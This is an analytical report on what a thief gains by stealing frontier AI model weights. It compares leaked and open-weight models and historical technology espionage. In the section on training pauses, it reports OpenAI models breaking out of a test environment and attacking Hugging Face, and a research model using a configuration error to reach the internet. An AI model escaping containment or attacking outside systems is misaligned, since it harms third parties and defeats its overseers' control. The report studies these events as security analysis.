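The chips in a frontier training run have to work as one machine, and parts of it often break. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. A company without good software for this would lose a large share of its chips' working time.

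New data centers and power supplies can take years to build. Software takes less time, and any company that already trains large models has its own. Stealing a better version would make such a company's existing chips more productive. A newcomer would gain more from the software if it had a large cluster to run it on.

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, is the clearest public case of someone stealing this kind of asset. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he moved confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages covering Google's AI chips, the software that lets those chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them into a supercomputer.

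Ding then founded Zhisuan, a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, which mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". A startup has reasons to make such a job sound easy. The verdict established what Ding took, but it doesn't show that Zhisuan could have built a comparable system from it.

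In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction in August, finding too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned entities. The case is still good evidence that an insider can copy infrastructure secrets for a year,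 but it is no longer a proven case of spying for China.

### Staff and unwritten skill

Some of what a developer knows isn't in any file. An experienced researcher may have tacit knowledge, such as being able to tell from the first days of a training run that it will go wrong, or guess which results from a small model will hold for a large one, without being able to explain fully how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same training recipe can exist as code, as documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief with only the code would know which settings the developer chose but not why, which would make it harder to tell which ones to change for a different model or different chips.

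Companies build much of this skill by running expensive experiments. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure left out all the earlier research. They cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A rival that copied V3's final recipe would avoid many of the failed experiments, but its staff would also miss what DeepSeek's staff learned from them.

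The quickest way to acquire tacit knowledge is to hire people who have it. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to anyone who knows an American developer's secrets. He also guessed that only dozens of people at a company need to know the main details of any one breakthrough. That would make a secret easier to guard, but a rival also wouldn't have to hire many people to get it.

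At ordinary salaries, though, American companies have the advantage in hiring researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are still about twice as high after allowing for lower prices in China. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

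A rival could get one specialist's knowledge within weeks of hiring them. Matching a whole team would take much longer, perhaps a year or more, because its members specialize in different parts of the work and have learned to do it together. A stolen model that is good at research could fill some of the gaps by suggesting experiments and finding faults in code. It would help less with what the developer's staff never wrote down, because it couldn't have learned that from text.

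### Revenue and user data

The victim still has its customers after a theft. Their payments fund chips, data and researchers for the next model and help the company raise money from investors. Anthropic reached a valuation of about $2 trillion at its stock-market debut in November 2026, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). At that valuation, selling new shares worth 1 percent of the company would bring in about $20 billion. A month earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reported that Anthropic had a new $63 billion debt deal for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

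Few rivals could quickly match this. A company that had stolen a model couldn't easily use it to raise money, because it would have to keep the theft secret. The victim's money is much less of an advantage against a large state, which could pay out of its own budget, though even a state can't always buy the chips it wants.

The thief could also try to reduce the victim's income by undercutting its prices. Epoch AI says the cost of research is the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit. A thief would not have to recover that cost and could charge little more than the cost of running the model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warns that Chinese companies could distill stolen models into smaller ones and offer similar capabilities at much lower prices. But these companies would need enough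 chips to serve their customers, and many businesses might refuse to send them confidential data.

The developer also keeps learning from its customers. Their requests show what people want a model to do, and their corrections and complaints show where it fails. If its privacy terms allow, the developer can turn these into training examples and new reinforcement learning tasks. The stolen weights reflect past feedback, but the thief gets none of the developer's new feedback. A company like Alibaba already collects similar information from its own many users, while an intelligence agency would have to do without it or find a company to work with.

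### Whether the thief has them too

The victim still has its insights and code after a theft, but others may now have them too. A developer can keep weights on a limited number of servers, but researchers need insights on their laptops, in shared documents and in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that isolating insights completely is "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

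They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The central idea of the transformer is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The experts they consulted considered human sources a serious threat at every level of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

The report describes five levels of protection for insights, alongside the five RAND had already defined for weights. It suggests that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights, which should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 2 for its insights, which should stop only moderate or untargeted efforts. A thief who got past the protection on the weights could presumably have got past the protection on the insights too.

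The July breach of OpenAI's code repository and the October breach of Anthropic's internal channels fit this pattern. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), three researchers from Hacktron got into OpenAI's repository in less than 72 hours, after spending under $3,000 on AI services. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. In October the FBI also arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a meeting room that executives used.

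The Anthropic case shows how much of a developer's work is outside its best-protected systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, a startup called Cathedral broke in while testing Anthropic's security. Its staff tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. thezvi calls this the scariest of the recent hacks, because both Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their work on Slack.

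It is hard to tell how much a rival could have learned from those messages, since messages that discuss a model don't necessarily explain how to build one. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Infobae reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, and that Cathedral has a reason to, since it sells cybersecurity to the government. Still, if a startup could read the messages within 12 hours, it would be unwise to assume that no intelligence agency ever had. Anthropic says it has found no sign that anyone else used the same flaws.

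Where the thief copied the weights also affects what else they could have taken. A thief who took a deployed model from a data center that serves customers might never have had access to the research team's code or messages, but one who took an unfinished model from the training cluster probably had access to at least some of the training code. The victim should therefore check what else the same accounts and machines could reach, and assume that the thief has any insights stored there.

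Knowledge also spreads between companies without theft. Epoch AI describes how researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct other companies' methods from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. On this view, a victim would have lost exclusive use of many of its insights within a year anyway, and theft makes that happen sooner.

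Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. Even a company that understood a new method on the day a rival released it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders also learn from smaller companies by reading what they publish and hiring their staff. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, whose combined computing budget in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, still spent far more on experiments than on final training runs. If they could have copied what the leaders knew, they would have needed fewer experiments.

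Epoch AI says its evidence is limited, and it was considering companies that mostly have to reconstruct methods from the outside. A thief with the code would be faster. In the two-year example, a thief who learned every new method as soon as the victim did would be behind by a factor of 10 instead of 80, with the remaining gap due to having only a tenth of the victim's chips.

### The next model

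Of the victim's assets, a thief is least likely to have the model the victim hasn't finished. The examples from 2026 suggest that developers' internal models are usually weeks or months ahead of those they sell. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff were up to three and a half months ahead of ordinary customers.

OpenAI used a model for mathematics well before customers could. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the papers, published in October, came from the same model as OpenAI's claim the month before about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Even so, anyone who had stolen OpenAI's best public model that September would have lacked a system that its researchers were already using.

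A stolen model can fall behind quickly. According to thezvi, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and it looked like a large improvement, although outsiders couldn't yet use it. A thief who copied Argon the day it was announced would have had Google's second-best model two weeks later, and Google must already have been working on Carbon at the time of the theft.

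An internal model that is ahead of the public ones may not be ahead of a competitor's internal model. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how much work it takes to solve certain logic problems. thezvi reports that Anthropic then published its own disproof, which it dated to 16 October and which Claude had found independently. If the thief is a close competitor, the victim's next model may be little or no better than the thief's own next model.

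The thief could also take the internal model. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the most valuable targets, especially those that help with AI research or produce training data. The stolen copy's snapshot age would then be close to zero, and the victim's advantage would consist of unfinished training runs, new data and plans. The victim could turn these into a better model in perhaps a few months with a new training run, or in only a few weeks with extra reinforcement learning, as with Mistral Large 4.

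### When the victim stops training

All of this assumes that the victim keeps training, but OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that this pause was partial, and OpenAI wrote that it "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer.

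The September pause was shorter but seems to have been broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defenses, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models that day.

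The earlier example, in which the follower gains 12 points a year after the theft and the leader gains 15, gives a rough estimate of how much a pause shortens the lead, measured as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The lead grows by a quarter of a day for each day that both train, and shrinks by a full day for each day that the leader pauses. An 11-day pause therefore leaves the lead about 14 days shorter than it would have been without the pause.

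That is a small loss for a developer with a lead of several months. But a year after the theft, the leader in this example is only three months ahead, so a three-month pause would let the follower catch up. If the leader instead paused right after the theft, when the stolen model was still its newest, the thief could move ahead as soon as it improved its copy.

The calculation probably overstates the effect of a short pause on training, since researchers can still analyze results and prepare the next run. But OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally in September. If those models speed up research, its staff would have lost that help for 11 days, while a thief could have kept running a stolen copy.

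The security measures that follow a theft might also slow the victim down for much longer. The strictest measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would prevent researchers from working remotely, restrict their travel and limit them to one secret area of research. Aschenbrenner thought the United States would clearly be better off progressing at 90 percent of its former speed and keeping its secrets than losing them all. In the example, a leader that slowed down by 10 percent would still gain 13.5 points a year against the follower's 12. If it slowed down by 20 percent, it would gain only 12, and its lead would stop growing.

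## Compare with AI models whose weights became public

Rivals have many times obtained a model's complete weights without stealing them, either because the developer published them or because someone with authorized access shared them. These cases are the closest thing to a public test of what a theft would do. If having the weights were enough to end a lead, the developers of these models should have lost their positions soon afterwards.

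### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published a paper and the code for running the models, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March a Stanford group introduced Alpaca, the same small model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The total cost was less than $600. The group could have got the weights from Meta with permission, so it may have had them for up to 17 days by then. Another academic team released Vicuna on 30 March and estimated, using GPT-4 as the judge, that it had about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

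That estimate was too generous. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap on tasks their training examples didn't cover. They thought a better base model would help more, but people couldn't learn how to make one from LLaMA's weights.

Meta seems to have lost very little from the leak of LLaMA's weights. In an internal memo that became public in May 2023, a Google engineer called Meta the clear winner because outsiders were improving its architecture for free. Llama 2 came out on 18 July, four and a half months after the leak. Meta had trained it on about 40 percent more text and let most companies use it commercially, so outsiders had little reason to keep working with the leaked model. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026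 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. The leak probably didn't cause this, since it had happened almost three years earlier.

### A leaked Mistral model, January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu to Hugging Face. Testers noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its API. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked miqu. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, and said the pre-training had ended on the day Mistral released its 7B model in late September 2023, four months before the upload.

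The uploaded files were compressed copies meant for running the model, but within days hobbyists had converted them to a format they could train. Over the next few weeks they fine-tuned the model and merged it with other models derived from Llama 2. No company had a license to use it, which kept it out of openly sold products. Mensch didn't seem very worried, and suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

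Mistral released Mistral Large on 26 February, 29 days after the leak. It scored 81.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 75.3 percent for Mistral Medium. If miqu was about as good as Medium, Mistral's customers could then buy a clearly better model than the leaked one.

Mistral had also received another developer's weights, those of Meta's Llama 2. Meta published them on 18 July 2023, so Mistral took at most ten weeks to retrain the model, including the wait for its computing cluster.

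### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1 is a better test because it was close to the best models in the world when DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025. According to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark*, R1 and the earlier V3 triggered a sell-off in technology stocks and raised questions about how much American companies were spending on AI.

Microsoft was offering R1 on its cloud service by 29 January. On 18 February Perplexity, an AI search company, published a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Researchers at Hugging Face started a project to recreate the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released.

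DeepSeek lost some customers because it released R1's weights. In February it stopped accepting new payments for its API for nearly three weeks because it was short of servers, while companies with more chips were selling access to the same model. Tencent added R1 to its Yuanbao assistant in mid-February, and in early March Yuanbao passed DeepSeek's own app in downloads on Apple's Chinese app store. Tencent's advertising and its huge WeChat audience must have helped, but it drew users away from DeepSeek partly by running DeepSeek's own model. A thief with plenty of chips and customers could do the same.

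DeepSeek also lost its place as the leading developer of open-weight models, but releasing its weights doesn't seem to have been the main reason. In spring 2025, a little over three months after R1 came out, the newsletter article *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* suggested that Alibaba's Qwen3 might take the top position. Alibaba built Qwen3 on its own base models rather than R1's weights, though it may have learned from DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek responded on 28 May with an updated R1 that scored 87.5 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, up from 70 percent. That put it ahead of Qwen3 on this test until Alibaba passed it again in July.

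By August 2026 DeepSeek's main strength was price. Daily Sabah cites an estimate by the research firm Artificial Analysis that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost an average of 3 cents per test, compared with 86 cents for Moonshot's Kimi K3. So DeepSeek was still competing a year and a half after it gave away R1, then its best model, even though it had fewer chips than many of the companies that had downloaded it.

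### Cursor and Kimi K2.5, early 2026

Cursor, which sells a program for writing software with AI, is the clearest case of a company building a competitive product on another company's weights. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* explains that Cursor depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for models while competing with them for customers, which left it little control over its prices. It therefore wanted a strong model of its own.

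Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, a copy of the model's documentation, lists a correction dated 29 January 2026, so the weights were public by about then. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* dates the launch of Composer 2 to 19 March, which is seven weeks later. The investor Tunguz puts the gap at eight weeks.

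In those weeks Cursor continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of mostly code, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real sessions in its product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on CursorBench, a private test made from the work of Cursor's engineers. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent, below the 44.2 percent of Cursor's existing model. After the extra training it scored 61.3 percent, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. A checkpoint that is disappointing at first can therefore be a valuable base for more training.

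The gain looks smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs. Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent, and Moonshot had reported 73.0 percent for the original Kimi K2.5, although Kimi K2.5 scored only 65.1 percent in Cursor's own test setup. Cursor probably improved the model most at the work its customers do.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's public Kimi weights but still needed a lot of computing power. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, so Cursor must have used roughly three times as much as Moonshot used on the base. This comparison leaves out Moonshot's failed experiments and data work, which Cursor didn't have to repeat. But Cursor had assets that many thieves would lack, such as a training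 system it had used for two earlier models and over a million daily users.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April, a month after Composer 2, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor still used the older K2.5 checkpoint for Composer 2.5, released on 18 May. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training now made up 85 percent of the total compute. The checkpoint had been public for nearly four months by then, yet Cursor could still turn it into a model that matched leading American ones on some programming tests. This suggests that a stolen copy can stay useful for months, because the thief can keep building on it even after a newer model from the victim makes it less impressive as a product.

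Cursor eventually began training a successor from scratch, with ten to twenty times as much compute as its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*. It could do this because SpaceX, which bought the company in August, supplied the chips.

Moonshot and Cursor test their models with different software, so it is hard to tell whether K2.6 put Moonshot back ahead of Cursor in programming. Moonshot's general position did improve over the year. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports Alibaba's figures for a test of command-line work, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 percent in November, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 percent. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Moonshot said it was proud of Cursor's Composer 2 and described Cursor's access to its model as part of an authorized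 commercial partnership.

Anthropic and OpenAI had the most to lose from Composer 2. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens for it, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6. If someone had built a similar product on stolen Claude weights, it could have taken customers from Anthropic, which trained Claude.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made more limited use of Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of training Inkling, which it released in July. Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company also borrowed the architecture of DeepSeek's V3. But it trained Inkling's weights from scratch, on 45 trillion tokens, according to NeuronFeed.

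Inkling came out five and a half months after Kimi K2.5, and the company, as quoted by Willison, said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. A thief who took the same route would have to pay for a full training run and would get much less direct benefit from the stolen model.

### How long recipients took

The dates give rough estimates of the absorption delay, the time between getting a model and first using it effectively. Days in the table are counted from the date in the second column.

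| Model | Weights available | What a recipient did | Days | Originator's next model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Gerganov's program ran it on a laptop | 7 | Llama 2 | 137 |
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Stanford fine-tuned it | 10 | Llama 2 | 137 |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Mistral finished retraining it | 71 | Llama 3 | 275 |
| miqu | 28 January 2024 | Hobbyists made it trainable | A few | Mistral Large | 29 |
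| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Microsoft sold access to it | 9 | Updated R1 | 128 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Perplexity retrained it | 29 | Updated R1 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | By 29 January 2026 | Cursor launched Composer 2 | 49 | Kimi K2.6 | 81 |

The delay depends mostly on what the recipient wants to do with the weights. Running the model took up to about ten days, light retraining took between ten days and a month, and heavy retraining took seven to ten weeks. In every case, the originator's next model appeared well after a recipient had the weights working. A victim therefore can't count on a new release to make the stolen copy obsolete before the thief uses it, unless that release is only days away.

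### How these cases differ from a theft

Most of these models were behind the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after LLaMA leaked, so Meta had no overall lead to lose, and anyone who wanted a better model could pay for one. The theft of a leading model would therefore do more damage than these cases suggest. Consistent with this, rivals built their most competitive products on R1 and Kimi K2.5, the two models closest to the frontier.

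The papers, code and documentation released with some models bias the result the other way, because they make stolen weights seem quicker to use than they would be. Companies could start work on R1 at once because DeepSeek had explained its design, while a thief with only the weights would take longer. miqu had no paper or code, but existing software could run it because it shared Llama 2's architecture. Existing software may not be able to run a stolen frontier model. But a thief could ignore the law and sell or deploy a model like miqu, which law-abiding companies could not do.

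Everyone also received these models at about the same time, so no recipient gained an advantage over the others. Outsiders published many of their improvements, which Meta or DeepSeek could then use. A single thief would keep the model and any improvements secret, so the victim would probably lose more to that thief than these developers lost to any one recipient. But the dates in the table come from the fastest of many thousands of recipients, and a particular thief working in secret is likely to be slower.

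The comparison also suffers from selection bias. DeepSeek and Moonshot chose to publish their weights, presumably because they expected to gain from it. Developers that expect to lose a lot keep their weights secret, so open releases understate how much those developers would lose if their weights got out.

Most of these differences suggest that a theft would do more damage than the open releases did, and that the thief would take longer to benefit. A fair estimate of the absorption delay for an established AI company with spare chips is two to six weeks to run a stolen model of conventional design, and two to four months to turn it into something substantially better. The upper figures allow for delays from secrecy and missing documentation, which none of these cases measures. A thief with no experience of training or serving large models could take much longer.

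### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

A developer's choice to publish or withhold its weights may also show how valuable it thinks they are. Alibaba published the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026. When it launched the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November, it sold the 2.4-trillion-parameter model only through its own apps and API. Alibaba may have decided that its best weights were too valuable to give away.

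That would read too much into one decision, because Alibaba had usually kept its Max models closed and returned to that practice with Qwen4-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the closed Max models back to January 2025, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* describes the August release as a change of strategy.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have given a reason specific to Qwen4-Max. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?*, an undated page on its website, says that in general the company offers its most capable models only through its own tools and API so that it can monitor their use, enforce rules and keep updating their safety measures. This reason has some independent support, though a company might prefer to give it even if its main concern was money.

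Chinese developers face new pressure over cyberattacks, Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. The same month, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba can switch off foreign access to an API if the rules change, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Stan adds that Alibaba had removed training data meant to improve its model's attack skills. Neither report gives the draft rules as Alibaba's reason for withholding the weights.

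The commercial explanation is also plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation either. Jordamøn, writing in April about earlier closed models, pointed to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. When a company publishes its weights, other cloud providers can sell access to the same model at a lower price, as DeepSeek found. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Alibaba also promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models, which would keep developers using its software while the best model earned money. However, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max only four months after Jordamøn's article, when it presumably still wanted the cloud revenue.

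Even if money was the main reason, the decision would mostly show that Alibaba wanted to protect its income from selling access to the model. It could want that without believing that rivals would use the weights to overtake its research. Alibaba also had little left to hide from anyone who had downloaded its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* gives Alibaba's own scores on DeepSWE, a programming test, as 69.3 percent for Qwen3.8-Max and 75.7 percent for Qwen4-Max. By that measure, Alibaba was withholding a 6.4-point improvement that took about three and a half months of work.

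## Compare with earlier thefts of technology

None of the AI cases is old enough to show whether a company that starts from someone else's model can keep up with that model's developer for years. The Soviet Union, East Germany and China copied older foreign technologies on a large scale, and historians and economists have studied how long the copying took and what happened afterwards.

### The Tu-4 bomber

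In 1944 three American B-29 bombers flying against Japan landed in Siberia, and the Soviet Union kept them. The B-29 had entered service that May and was the most advanced bomber of the war. Soviet engineers had complete, working aircraft but no drawings, tools or factory records. Someone who steals only a model's checkpoint is in a similar position.

Andrei Tupolev's design bureau was already working on a comparable bomber. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet government dropped that project in June 1945 and ordered an exact copy of the B-29, to be finished within two years. Researchers quoted by CBS News found that 900 factories and research institutes took part. Their staff measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, made 40,000 detailed drawings, and worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. They didn't have to copy the engine, because Soviet industry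 had a suitable one, descended from an American engine it had built under license before the war.

The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order, and entered service in 1949. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* counts more than 270 in Soviet regiments by 1950. By then the United States had been using the much larger B-36 since 1948, and the jet-powered B-47 had been flying since December 1947. In 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many B-29s over Korea that the Americans stopped flying B-29s by day. The Tu-4 would have been just as vulnerable to American jets. It also lacked the range to attack the United States and return, but it gave the Soviet Union a strategic bomber force that Western countries had to defend against.

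The dates of first flights roughly show whether the Soviet Union then kept pace. The Tu-4 flew 56 months after the B-29. The Tu-16, a jet bomber, flew in April 1952, 52 months after the B-47. But the long-range Tu-95 flew that November, only seven months after the American B-52. The Tu-95 was slower and propeller-driven, so it was not the B-52's equal, but Soviet bomber design was clearly not falling further behind.

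Copying the B-29 probably helped the Soviet aircraft industry advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the copy, the Tu-4, with modernizing the whole industry, from the design bureaus to the smallest parts suppliers. It is hard to say how much the copying contributed to later progress, because the Soviet Union also obtained jet technology from Germany and Britain after the war.

### Soviet atomic espionage

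Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project obtained information rather than hardware. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the Stanford historian describes how the Soviet Union used that information. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin made the Soviet bomb project his highest priority only after Hiroshima, in August 1945. Soviet physicists were under pressure to work fast, so they based their first bomb on the American design.

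The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Americans were shocked at the speed, but Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had originally promised a bomb by 1947.

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are between six months and two years. Georgy Flerov, one of the Soviet physicists, put it at one or two years at most in a conversation described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and FAS mentions estimates of about two years for all the Western informants together. Holloway thinks the Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.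 If it had taken them another six to 24 months, the gap between the first American and Soviet tests would have been 55 to 73 months instead of 49, which would mean espionage shortened it by between a tenth and a third.

The people who knew most about the Soviet bomb project also had the most at stake in how much credit the spies received. History Today reports that former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb in the 1990s, and that angry scientists published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it left many questions for them to solve. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration. That fairly describes where the design came from, but it doesn't establish how much later the test would have happened without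 the spies.

Espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fairly little time because the main delays came from getting uranium and running the plants, not from the design. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium, and it found large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. Its first plutonium reactor had to close for a year, and its enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By that year the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Because Soviet troops controlled eastern Germany, scientists were also able to find a hidden store of 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If he was right, that one store may have helped about as much as years of spying.

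Secrecy also made the stolen information less useful. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them redo the work independently. An AI company that had stolen a model might similarly have to hide the model's origin from most of its engineers, which would slow them down.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether the Soviet Union could keep pace without copying. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and showed the intelligence to only one. Andrei Sakharov, in the group that hadn't seen it, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The American concept proved unworkable, so the stolen information may have delayed the other group. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a more powerful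 type of hydrogen bomb, which Holloway believes its scientists had worked out for themselves. The United States had first tested this type in November 1952, so the gap was 36 months, 13 months shorter than for the first atomic bomb.

### Unwritten skill in weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge that documents alone can't pass on (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*), is crucial to nuclear weapons design. They conclude that if every experienced designer retired without training a successor, people who later wanted a bomb would be closer to reinventing it than copying it.

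The physicists who built the first bomb badly underestimated this part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

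Countries that started with more information did not build a bomb faster. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb about 27 months later. The equivalent Soviet laboratory, which had Fuchs's description from the start, opened in spring 1946 and took about 40 months. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and first tested one 69 months later.

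These dates don't prove that missing skill caused the delay, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including nuclear material, processing plants, money, several kinds of specialist and an institution that can manage a huge construction project. Any of these could have been the main obstacle.

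### East German industrial espionage

The best statistical evidence on stolen technology comes from East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) spied on Western companies for decades. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much the East German economy gained from the spying. East Germany kept stealing new information throughout the period studied, so the case resembles continuing access more than a single theft.

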